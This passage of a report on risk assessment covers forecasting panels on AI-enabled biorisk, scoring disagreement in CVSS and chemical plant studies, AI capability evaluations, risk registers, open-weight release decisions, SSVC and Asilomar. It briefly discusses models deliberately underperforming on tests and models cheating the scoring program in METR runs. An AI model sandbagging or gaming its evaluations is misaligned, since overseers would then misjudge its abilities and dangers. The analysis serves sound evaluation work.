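The factors are not independent, because more criminals will probably attempt an attack if it succeeds more often. If 70 groups attack when the developer's model can evade alarms and 50 when it can't, the average is still 60, but the expected loss before the test is $52 million instead of $48 million. It rises to about $77 million if the model passes. A Bayesian network can include this link, but the cyber study left it out to keep the calculations manageable.

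A hidden weakness in the tests could do more harm because it would affect every factor. If testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, the benchmark score would be too low, and so would every estimate based on it. Averaging over more experts or running more simulations would not correct the error, because they would all use the same wrong score.

Experts can also misjudge an average by picturing a typical case. Suppose 99 thefts cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $101 million. The average is $2 million, but an expert who thinks of an ordinary theft will say $1 million, half the true figure. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend modelling the rare, very expensive cases separately.

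### False precision

A figure such as $48 million looks more certain than it is. Executives may remember the number and forget the range, or choose assumptions that keep the number below a limit. The range can also mislead, because it reflects only the uncertainty the experts thought to express. Murray and his co-authors agree that their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that people can correct a number more easily than a word.

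This reply works when the events are common enough to count. The developer's estimate implies 24 successful thefts a year. If investigators find only five, the estimate was almost certainly too high, because five would be surprisingly few even at the lowest success rate of 2%, which implies 12. The developer would then have to find out whether it had overestimated the criminals or banks had improved their defences. If it had predicted only that thefts would "increase significantly", it could probably have defended that prediction whether investigators found five thefts or 24.

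Estimates of the risk of rare disasters are hard to check against outcomes. Ten years will pass without a disaster about 97% of the time if the yearly chance is 0.3%, and about 86% of the time if it is 1.5%. A decade without a disaster therefore does little to show which estimate is right. To find mistakes sooner, an organisation has to check the smaller predictions on which the estimate depends.

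### How panels have fared on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, has asked panels for both kinds of prediction about biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

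Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute concluded that the experts were underestimating current AI. It also thought that AI had probably reached a second level the study asked about, for answering long questions on biological threats.

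The panel also estimated how much safeguards would help. It put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These figures cannot be checked directly, but they show that the panel expected the two measures together to remove most of the added risk.

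A later study found the opposite mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some without biological safeguards.

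| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the largest errors, although they knew the most about laboratory work. But the study compared small groups of forecasters on one trial, so it is weak evidence that superforecasters are generally better at such questions. The trial was also inconclusive about AI. If its two groups were about the same size, the percentages amount to five people in one and four in the other, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

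The studies suggest a problem with estimating risk from benchmark scores. The first panel expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass a difficult test, while the second greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. These errors might partly cancel out in an estimate of total risk, but assessors can't rely on that.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, after learning the trial's result. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. They expected about 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeating the trial would therefore test their forecasts long before anyone could count outbreaks.

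## What makes an assessment repeatable

The forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2% because they had learned the result of a trial. An estimate can also change without new evidence, because someone else does the work or the same person reads the question differently on another day. An organisation that follows a risk over time has to know whether the risk has changed or only the assessment.

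### Repeatable, reproducible and auditable

An assessment is repeatable if the same team gets the same result when it assesses the same case again, and reproducible if a different team does. It is auditable if someone who took no part in it can follow the record from the evidence to the conclusion and check each step.

A procedure can be repeatable, reproducible or auditable without being all three. The regional bank's head of IT might always rate flaws in the old payment system "high" because she remembers a bad outage, while her deputy always rates the same flaws "medium". Their ratings are repeatable but not reproducible. A vendor's scoring program that gives everybody the same score for the same flaw is repeatable and reproducible, but nobody can audit it if the vendor keeps the formula secret. A consultant's assessment is easy to audit if he writes down all his guesses and reasons, even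 if he guesses differently next month.

Repeatable assessments can still be wrong. A checklist that rates every case "low" is perfectly repeatable but useless. Inconsistency does limit accuracy, though, because when two ratings of the same case differ, at least one is wrong. If two assessors disagree on 40% of cases, their average error rate is at least 20%, whatever the right answers are.

### Measuring agreement

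The share of cases on which two assessors agree can be misleading when most cases get the same rating. Two people who each rate 95% of cases "low" without looking at them will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

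Suppose two teams agree on 80 of 100 cases. If each team rates half of the cases "high" and half "low", they would agree on 50% by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Now suppose each team rates only ten cases "high", and they disagree about every case that either team rates "high". They still agree on 80 cases, all of them "low", but chance agreement is now 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11, which means the teams agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

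A small organisation has few cases to compare. If two of the bank's staff agree on 16 out of 20 flaws, their long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Twenty cases are enough to reveal a serious problem, but too few to show that a new form has slightly improved agreement.

### Scoring software flaws

Many organisations rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "high" and scores from 9.0 as "critical". According to the CVSS specification, the score should not depend on who assesses the flaw.

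To test this, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score four flaws each from short descriptions, as reported in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. The researchers focused on three of the eight questions in CVSS.

| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
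| Where does the attack come from? | PDF flaw in Google Chrome | The network | About 70% |
| Where does the attack come from? | PDF flaw in Adobe Acrobat | The local machine | About 60% |
| Must the victim do something? | Website flaw that needs a malicious link | Yes | 76% |
| Must the victim do something? | Website flaw that hides code in a page | Yes | 58% |
| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Each of five flaws | No | About 60% |

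When opinion splits 60 to 40, two participants chosen at random agree 52% of the time, hardly more than if they had tossed coins.

The participants had understandable reasons to disagree. A malicious PDF may arrive by email, but it does its damage when a program on the victim's computer opens it. Someone who visits an infected page has taken an action, though the attacker did not have to persuade them to. The official CVSS guidance on such cases is spread over three documents, which about 30% of participants had never read.

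These choices can change how urgent a flaw looks. With the official answers, the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8, which is "high". If an assessor decides that the attack comes from the network, the score rises to 8.8. If she also decides that the damage spreads beyond the program, it reaches 9.6, which is "critical". A bank that repairs critical flaws overnight and high ones within a month might therefore repair the same flaw on either schedule, depending on who scored it.

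Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity level of at least one flaw, and 51 of the 118 ratings changed. At least one rating in each changed pair was wrong, so more than a fifth of the ratings across both rounds must have been wrong.

Years of experience made no measurable difference, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. The effect of formal training is unclear because only 11 participants had taken the official course on the version of CVSS used in the study. One participant deliberately chose an implausible answer because it produced the low score he thought the flaw deserved. An organisation can make this harder by having assessors finalise their answers before they see the score.

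The study probably overstates everyday disagreement. Wunder and colleagues chose questions and types of flaw that experienced users had called contentious, and participants worked alone, whereas at work colleagues review most people's scores at least occasionally. But the flaws included examples of the three most dangerous types on a widely used list, so assessors often meet such cases. Working in teams doesn't guarantee consistency either, since the Leuven teams got uneven results with STRIDE.

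### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

European researchers have repeatedly asked several teams to analyse the same chemical plant. In the first exercise, from 1988 to 1990, eleven teams reached very different results, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, *ASSURANCE*, 2000). The ASSURANCE project set out to find those causes between 1998 and 2001.

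*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a project in which seven teams analysed the risks of a plant that stored ammonia, a poisonous gas, in refrigerated and pressurised tanks. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and a regulator. They had the same documents, visited the site and could question its staff. Each team used its own methods, so the project measured how much competent analysts differ rather than how consistent any single method is.

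Six of the teams estimated how often certain accidents would happen. When their answers differed widely, the organisers set some of the inputs, such as the length of each pipe, and the teams calculated again.

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, at first | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
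| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, most of the disagreement was about what the question meant. Some teams considered 100 metres of pipe or less, and others considered 900. One assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, and others assumed that it was always in use. Going from 100 metres to 900 multiplies the estimate by 9, and going from 20 hours to a full year multiplies it by 438, so together these choices can change the estimate nearly 4,000-fold even if the teams agree on how often pipes break. When all the estimates were based on 10 metres of pipe and 8,000 hours of use, the highest was only six times the lowest.

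For the truck's unloading arm, one team divided the accident into four causes but found failure data for only one. It guessed figures for the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. Its analysis was more thorough than the other teams', but this made its answer depend more on judgement. Common inputs do not guarantee agreement. For the truck's tank, the spread of estimates grew after the organisers fixed the inputs, because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

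The teams also disagreed about how bad an accident would be. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would break. Lauridsen and colleagues considered the definition of the scenario the most important source of uncertainty. For one of the pressurised tanks, estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A planner who banned housing within that distance would close off 44 times as much land using the longest estimate as using the shortest.

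Despite these differences, the six teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, so their analyses would have been more useful for deciding which danger to deal with first than for deciding whether the plant met a fixed limit. The seventh team ranked the accidents differently, mainly because it only counted how many independent failures each accident would require and did not consider how likely those failures were.

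A single team cannot tell how much other teams' estimates would differ from its own. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the error ranges that teams gave for their own estimates were much narrower than the differences between teams. An organisation that has only one assessment should therefore treat the stated range as too narrow, unless it has evidence that other teams would get similar results.

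Inspectors may also differ. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes a later project in which national authorities from Central and Eastern Europe reviewed an existing risk analysis of a Hungarian plant. They all used the same documents and software, which is a way to isolate the effect of their own judgement.

### Test set-up and AI scores

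An AI model's test score depends on choices, as an analyst's estimate does, even though the score looks more objective. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

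The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. If a developer tested its old model with the standard set-up and its new one with the better tools, it could mistake a change of tools for a leap in ability. But the higher score is better evidence of what a skilled user could do with the model. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but a hacking test could have the same problem. If a developer had to restrict its model once it scored 75%, the choice of set-up could determine whether the restriction applied.

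The rules for counting a success can matter even more. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

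Such a large gap can arise because success rates often fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate drops by 10 percentage points each time the length of the task doubles. Counting another 20% of runs at each length as successes then quadruples the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, for example from 10 hours to 40. Which way of counting is right depends on the purpose of the assessment. A model that tricks the scoring program has not done the task, so it would be a poor substitute for an employee. But the trick may be a sign of hacking ability, so a security assessor should not simply record a failure.

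Other details of a test can affect the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends using the same prompts for each model, trying several wordings of a question, and checking whether a model that failed was unable to answer or refused to. It also advises developers to remove test questions that a model may have seen in training. Two careful teams using an identical set-up could still get different results by chance, especially from as few attempts as the ten on the simulated company network.

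### What to record

These studies suggest what an assessor has to record so that others can repeat the work. The 10-inch pipe shows the need to record the scope and assumptions, and the AI tests show the need to record the set-up, the effort and the scoring rules. The invented entries below show what the developer in the running example might record.

| Item | The developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Criminal gangs robbing small banks through one vendor's software. State hacking services left out. |
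| Assumptions | The gang can already launder money. The test network has no alarms. |
| System version | The model as of 3 March, with a debugger and web search, and without refusal training. |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers for two weeks. Three set-ups, ten attempts per task with each. Result from the best set-up. |
| Method | Fourth version of the threat model template. Runs with cheating counted separately. |
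| Dissent | One of four assessors puts the success rate at 6% instead of 4%, because an exploit that works at one bank will work at others. |

Elicitation effort is the work that went into getting the model's best performance. Without a record of it, a reader cannot tell whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or nobody tried very hard to find it. The system version matters because developers often change models and their tools, and may retire the old version before anyone can repeat the test. Keeping the full transcripts at least lets a later assessor rescore the old runs under a different rule.

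Scope is harder to define for a general-purpose AI model than for a pipe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scope has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that what a model can do depends on its prompts and on the tools and other systems connected to it. The paper finds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. If a record does not list the misuses the assessor considered, readers may assume that a danger it leaves out is small.

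A simple way to test a record is to give it to a colleague who was not involved and ask her to repeat the assessment. If she has to ask a question before she can start, the answer belongs in the record. The bank can also add a few old cases to each month's batch, without their earlier ratings, to see whether its staff still rate them the same way.

### The risk register

A risk register lists the risks an organisation knows about. For each one it gives the current estimate, the reasons for that estimate, the person responsible and the event or date that will trigger a new assessment. In a versioned register, staff add a new entry when an estimate changes and keep the old one. With the figures from its threat model, the bank's entries for theft through the payment system might look like this.

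| Version | Yearly chance of theft | What changed | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (March) | 2.9% | First estimate, without the AI model | None |
| 2 (April) | 7.4% | The AI model makes flaws in the website easier to find and use | Fraud team: 8.8%, because it expects twice as many stolen passwords |
| 3 (May) | 1.9% | The bank introduced second approval of large payments | Fraud team: 2.2%, for the same reason |

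If the bank had overwritten version 2, a board member would see only that the risk had fallen from 2.9% to 1.9%. He might conclude that the AI model had made no difference and that second approval was an expensive way to cut the risk by one percentage point. The old versions also help when an assumption turns out to be wrong. If the bank learns that its checks stop only half of false payments instead of four-fifths, it can find every estimate that relied on the old figure.

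### Standard questions and honest disagreement

Standardising can make assessors appear to agree when they do not. A form with one box for the rating has no room for a minority view. If official guidance requires everyone to count visiting a web page as user interaction, CVSS scores will become more consistent, but the people who disagreed may have had a point, because an attack that needs no persuasion is harder for a victim to avoid. And if every team has to use the same table of failure rates, an error in the table will affect them all, and their agreement will hide it.

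The ammonia plant suggests, as a partial answer, that an organisation can standardise the question and still leave assessors free to answer it differently. When the organisers fixed the length of the pipe and its hours of use, they removed a misunderstanding that had hidden how close the teams were. This did not suppress any real disagreement about how often pipes break. The sixfold gap that remained came from real disagreements, such as which failure data to use. Expert panels have had similar misunderstandings about the wording of their questions.

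This works only if the record keeps the different answers. Assessors should write down their own estimates before they discuss them, and anyone who still disagrees afterwards should record a number and a reason, as the bank's fraud team did. The decision-makers can then check whether the disagreement would change the decision. If the fraud team is right about stolen passwords, second approval is still the bank's best defence and separating the systems the next best, so the bank can act without settling the argument. In the developer's case, the dissenting assessor's 6% would raise the expected loss from $48 million to $72 million, which changes the decision only if the developer's limit lies between those two figures.

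Giving every assessor the same question does not help when they disagree about the question itself. For example, an assessor who thinks the developer was wrong to leave out state hacking services cannot express that in an estimate within the agreed scope, so she needs a place in the record to say it. For its most important assessments, an organisation can also have a second team start from the same evidence and choose its own scope and method. The two results will be harder to compare, but a mistake in the standard procedure is less likely to affect both.

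## What makes an assessment proportionate

An assessment is proportionate if its effort, its delay and the restriction that follows match what is at stake and what the organisation can still learn. Hiring a second team to check an assessment roughly doubles its cost, so an organisation can do this for only a few assessments.

An assessment can be proportionate in one respect but not in another. If a bank spends three weeks on a report about a flaw that an engineer could repair in an hour, it wastes little money but leaves the flaw open all that time. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic caused almost no delay and, by the company's account, was based on little evidence, yet it cut everyone off from two models. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months, but the restriction was mild because people could use smaller versions in the meantime.

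### When a further test is worth its cost

A further test is worth running if:

chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of the test

Suppose the developer in the running example plans to release its model with ordinary safeguards. A test that costs $200,000 has a 5% chance of showing that the model needs stronger safeguards, which would avoid $10 million in losses. The expected benefit of the test is $500,000 (0.05 × $10 million), so the developer should run it. The developer doesn't need to know the exact probability, because the test is worth running at any chance above 2%.

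The cost of a test includes any delay it causes. If the test held up the release for a week, and each day of delay cost $100,000, the total cost would be $900,000 and the test would no longer be worthwhile. The developer could avoid most of the delay by testing before training ends, or while a few trusted customers already use the model. The test can also lead to a worse decision. If there is a 10% chance that a wrong result leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards costing $1 million, these mistakes reduce the test's value by $100,000.

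A test is useful to decision-makers only if its result could change their decision. If the developer would restrict its model whenever the expected loss exceeded $30 million, it would gain little from refining an estimate of $2 million, and much more from refining the earlier estimate of $48 million, which could plausibly have been as low as $24 million. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises that a modest gain on benchmarks need not lead to in-depth testing if a model is far below a danger threshold, because the model would still be well below it even after allowing for a large measurement error.

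People can abuse the rule by choosing whatever estimate of the chance suits them. For example, an executive who wants a quick release can claim that no result would change the plan, which makes every test look worthless. Assessors can guard against this by writing down before the test which result would lead to which decision. The Forum mentions a similar practice, in which developers record their methods and scoring rules in advance, but warns that teams often discover flaws in a new test only while running it. A team may then have to change its recorded plan, and should note why.

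One test can also inform several decisions. A $2 million study would not be worth its cost for the release above, but it would be if it had the same value for each of five releases. The Forum suggests running the most expensive studies periodically and applying the results to similar models.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Under this rule, a test is worth far more when a developer cannot reverse its decision. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 million of harm a month. If customers use the model through the developer's own service, and the developer notices the harm and withdraws the model after a month, the loss is $10 million. If the developer has published the weights, copies stay in circulation, and the harm might continue for three years until defences catch up, reaching $360 million. A test with a 5% chance of preventing the harm is worth $500,000 in the first case and $18 million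 in the second.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can never take back a published model, so waiting keeps open the choice of whether to publish. If publication would bring users $1 million a month in benefits, offering the model only as a service for three months costs $3 million. Even a 1% chance of discovering the danger in that time is worth $3.6 million. Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed the framework with the consultancy Concordia AI, took this approach with its GLM-5.3 model. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered it to more people through a service, and finally published the weights.

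Waiting helps only if the danger becomes apparent while the developer can still act. The Forum notes that reversible releases are mainly useful for risks that grow gradually. They offer much less protection against a sudden disaster, such as one customer using the model to make a biological weapon.

Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for models that developers intend to publish. Attackers can undo a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and one skilled team can pass an unrestricted copy to others. Assessors should therefore test what a well-equipped attacker could make the model do with access to its weights, rather than how it behaves at release. Z.ai has a commercial interest in lenient rules for published models, so its support for stricter thresholds deserves some weight.

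The same framework gives reasons not to withhold models too readily. Defenders can run a published model on their own machines, which might help a regional bank that cannot afford Anthropic's prices. A model also adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable one, but because the available models change over time, the developer should periodically review the total risk.

### A ladder of assessments

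An organisation can keep its costs down by starting every case with a cheap assessment and moving only some cases to a more expensive one. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment and says developers often combine them or run them in parallel.

| Assessment | What it asks | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with earlier models | Is the new model no more capable than one already judged safe? | Days |
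| Bottleneck test | Can the model supply a step that most attackers cannot now complete? | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| Threat simulation | How far do people, or the model alone, get in a realistic attack? | Often much longer (the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks) |

The times for the first two come from the Forum's April 2025 report. Comparisons are quick because they mostly use automated benchmarks. Bottleneck tests need specialists to identify the difficult step and judge the results. The UK institute's simulated company network is an example of a threat simulation.

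An assessment moves from comparison to bottleneck tests if the new model outperforms earlier ones and may be near a threshold, or if the assessment reaches a trigger the developer set in advance, such as a date. A model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need specialist attention even if its benchmark scores are low. If the model removes every bottleneck the specialists can find, the developer can run a threat simulation or add strong safeguards without waiting for more evidence. Adding the safeguards immediately makes sense when they would be less of a burden than the simulation and the delay.

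Suppose a developer assesses 40 models and updates a year. A comparison costs $5,000, a bottleneck test $200,000 and a simulation $2 million. If all 40 get a comparison, ten of them also get a bottleneck test and one of those ten gets a simulation, the year's assessments cost $4.2 million. Simulating all 40 would cost $80 million.

Assessing models in stages saves resources but increases the chance of missing a dangerous one. If each of three assessments independently detects 90% of dangerous models, only 73% (0.9³) will be detected by all three. The simpler assessments should therefore pass cases upward on weak evidence, even if this causes more false alarms, because a missed case may get no further check. A bottleneck test can also miss a danger if the specialists chose the wrong bottleneck, or if an attacker combines two models that each supply what the other lacks.

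### Lighter duties for weaker and similar models

A small developer whose models are years behind the leading ones could waste most of its safety budget on threat simulations. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for such companies, starts with low-cost benchmarks. A developer can rely on these as long as its models meet three conditions:

- They score below a level set behind the best general models of, for example, early 2024.
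- They score well below those models and human experts on tests related to dangerous abilities.
- They have had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of the conditions, the developer must test it more thoroughly and add the safeguards it needs. The developer repeats the full assessment on triggers like Anthropic's, every six months or after a fourfold rise in effective compute. It stops frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is good enough for the model's abilities.

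METR's template could be strict or lenient, because each company fills in the exact scores. Either way, a limit tied to early 2024 does not rise as other companies' models improve. Tse and colleagues instead base the amount of testing on a model's distance from the current frontier, and recommend simplified evaluation for models well below it. In late 2026, such a model may still be more capable than the best model of early 2024. A similar choice between a moving and a fixed baseline arises when measuring uplift.

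The EU's Code of Practice also reduces duties for a model that is similar to one already judged safe. The earlier model must normally have completed the Code's full process, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. The developer may then skip the independent outside evaluators the Code would otherwise call for. Similarity is judged separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for lighter duties on biological weapons but not on hacking. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and a mistake in assessing the earlier model can carry over to the new one, as with G42's comparisons.

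### Sorting software flaws with SSVC

The regional bank has no model to test, but it may have to sort dozens of software flaws in a morning. It can do this with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which an analyst answers a few questions and follows a decision tree to an action instead of calculating a score. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC in 2019 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later made its own version, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. A guide from CISA (2022) sets out the questions.

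| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Are attackers using the flaw? | No evidence of it; a method is public; yes |
| Could an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in? | No; yes |
| How much control would the attacker gain over the vulnerable software? | Partial; total |
| How much do essential work and public well-being depend on it? | Low; medium; high |

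The tree has four outcomes. "Track" means the organisation repairs the flaw on its normal schedule. "Track\*" has the same schedule, but staff watch the flaw more closely. "Attend" brings in supervisors and calls for a faster repair, and "Act" also brings in the organisation's leaders and calls for repair as soon as possible. Of the 36 possible combinations of answers, 18 lead to Track, 4 to Track\*, 10 to Attend and 4 to Act.

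Suppose the bank's vendor reports a flaw that would give an attacker total control of the payment system. Payments are essential to the bank, so the answer to the last question is "high". The case could develop like this:

| Day | What the bank learns | Attackers using it? | Can they automate it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The vendor reports the flaw | No evidence | No | Track\* |
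| Tuesday | An AI model can find and attack vulnerable banks without human direction | No evidence | Yes | Attend |
| Thursday | A researcher publishes a working exploit | Method public | Yes | Attend |
| Next Monday | Criminals have used it against another bank | Yes | Yes | Act |

The AI model changes the outcome on Tuesday, before anyone has attacked. CISA's examples of barriers to automation include an attacker having to direct the work separately for each target, and an AI model could remove that barrier. If the importance of a program for booking meeting rooms is "low", the same flaw there would never go beyond Attend. But the bank should check whether an attacker could get from the booking program to the payment system. CISA lets analysts consider such combinations when they answer the question about automation.

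The tree fits new capabilities less well in other respects. All four combinations that lead to Act require evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. If AI lets criminals attack within hours of a flaw's disclosure, this evidence may arrive after the first losses. CISA also offers no "unknown" answer, so its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which may be a poor guide to what a new model makes possible. The bank could add a rule that treats a flaw as Act if an AI model can exploit it automatically and the affected system is open to the internet.

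There is little evidence on how well SSVC works. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied it and three other systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. SSVC's agreement with the others was close to chance, with kappas from −0.01 to 0.03. The systems measure different things, such as severity (CVSS) or the chance of an attack within 30 days, so the low agreement does not mean that SSVC was wrong.

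The study's results on workload are more useful. When the researchers rated the importance of every affected system as "medium", SSVC put 8, 13 and 37 flaws in its top three groups. When they rated everything "high", the top three groups held more than half the flaws. An organisation that calls all its systems essential will therefore get little help from the tree. The top three groups also held more than half the flaws when everything was "low", but this is probably because Koscinski and colleagues skipped empty groups when counting. A "low" rating can lead only to Track or Attend, so those two groups would include every flaw.

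*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compared SSVC with three other systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and also found a high degree of disagreement. Some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which makes one of the other three systems. Neither study set out to test whether two analysts give the same SSVC answers, or whether organisations that use SSVC suffer fewer break-ins. CISA says using SSVC has improved its own priorities, but gives no figures.

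The US government has nevertheless extended the method's use. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer action on lower-risk ones. Garrity, writing for the security company VulnCheck, reports that the order's deadlines are based on SSVC and that agencies had 180 days to start meeting them. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA issued the order partly because AI is increasing the number of known flaws and shortening the time available to repair them. The order doesn't bind the regional bank, though CISA encourages other organisations to follow it. Telling staff explicitly to defer some repairs is useful, because if they must treat every flaw as urgent, they have less time for the worst ones.

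### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked colleagues to postpone the experiments it considered most worrying. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to discuss how the work could resume.

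Participants at the meeting decided to match the containment to the estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments with ordinary laboratory precautions, but riskier ones would need special rooms and equipment, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants advised against a few experiments altogether, including some with highly dangerous pathogens.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Local committees at universities and institutes took on much of the review. The current guidelines also match the amount of review to the risk. A few kinds of experiment need NIH approval, and many others need the local committee's approval before they start. For some, researchers need only notify the committee when they begin, and a large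 group is exempt.

This routine was possible because the field was small enough for a voluntary pause to hold, microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous germs, and the NIH could withhold money from institutions that broke the rules. Researchers could also test the risks they feared. In the late 1970s, scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1978 onwards as such evidence accumulated.

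Critics say the organisers defined the problem too narrowly. The meeting concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in 2015 that scientists had decided which risks counted and left the public little say in the purposes of the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, dissatisfied with the NIH's rules, halted the higher-risk experiments for several months while a panel of residents examined them. The rules did not bind companies that took no NIH money, although many followed them voluntarily. Other critics, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, came to think the rules were needlessly strict.

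The narrow focus on containment probably helped biologists agree on rules quickly, because it left aside whether anyone should alter human genes, a question containment does little to settle. But a procedure that works well for accidents can make people think they have dealt with the other questions too. The AI developer also lacks some of the conditions that helped the biologists. A laboratory can destroy a bacterial culture, but nobody can recall published model weights, and no single funder can withhold money from every AI company.

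### Rare catastrophes

Proportionality is hardest to judge when the risk is a rare catastrophe. Suppose releasing a model would bring $50 million a year in benefits but carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a developer that compares expected losses with benefits would release the model. A developer that follows a strict precautionary rule would withhold it until someone showed that the disaster could not happen.

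Supporters of expected loss can point out that a strict precautionary rule may forbid every option. Releasing a hacking model might lead to a disaster, but so might withholding it, if defenders fail to find a flaw before attackers do. The rule also lets anyone block a decision by describing a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. Comparing expected losses at least requires people to count the harm on both sides and say how likely they think it is.

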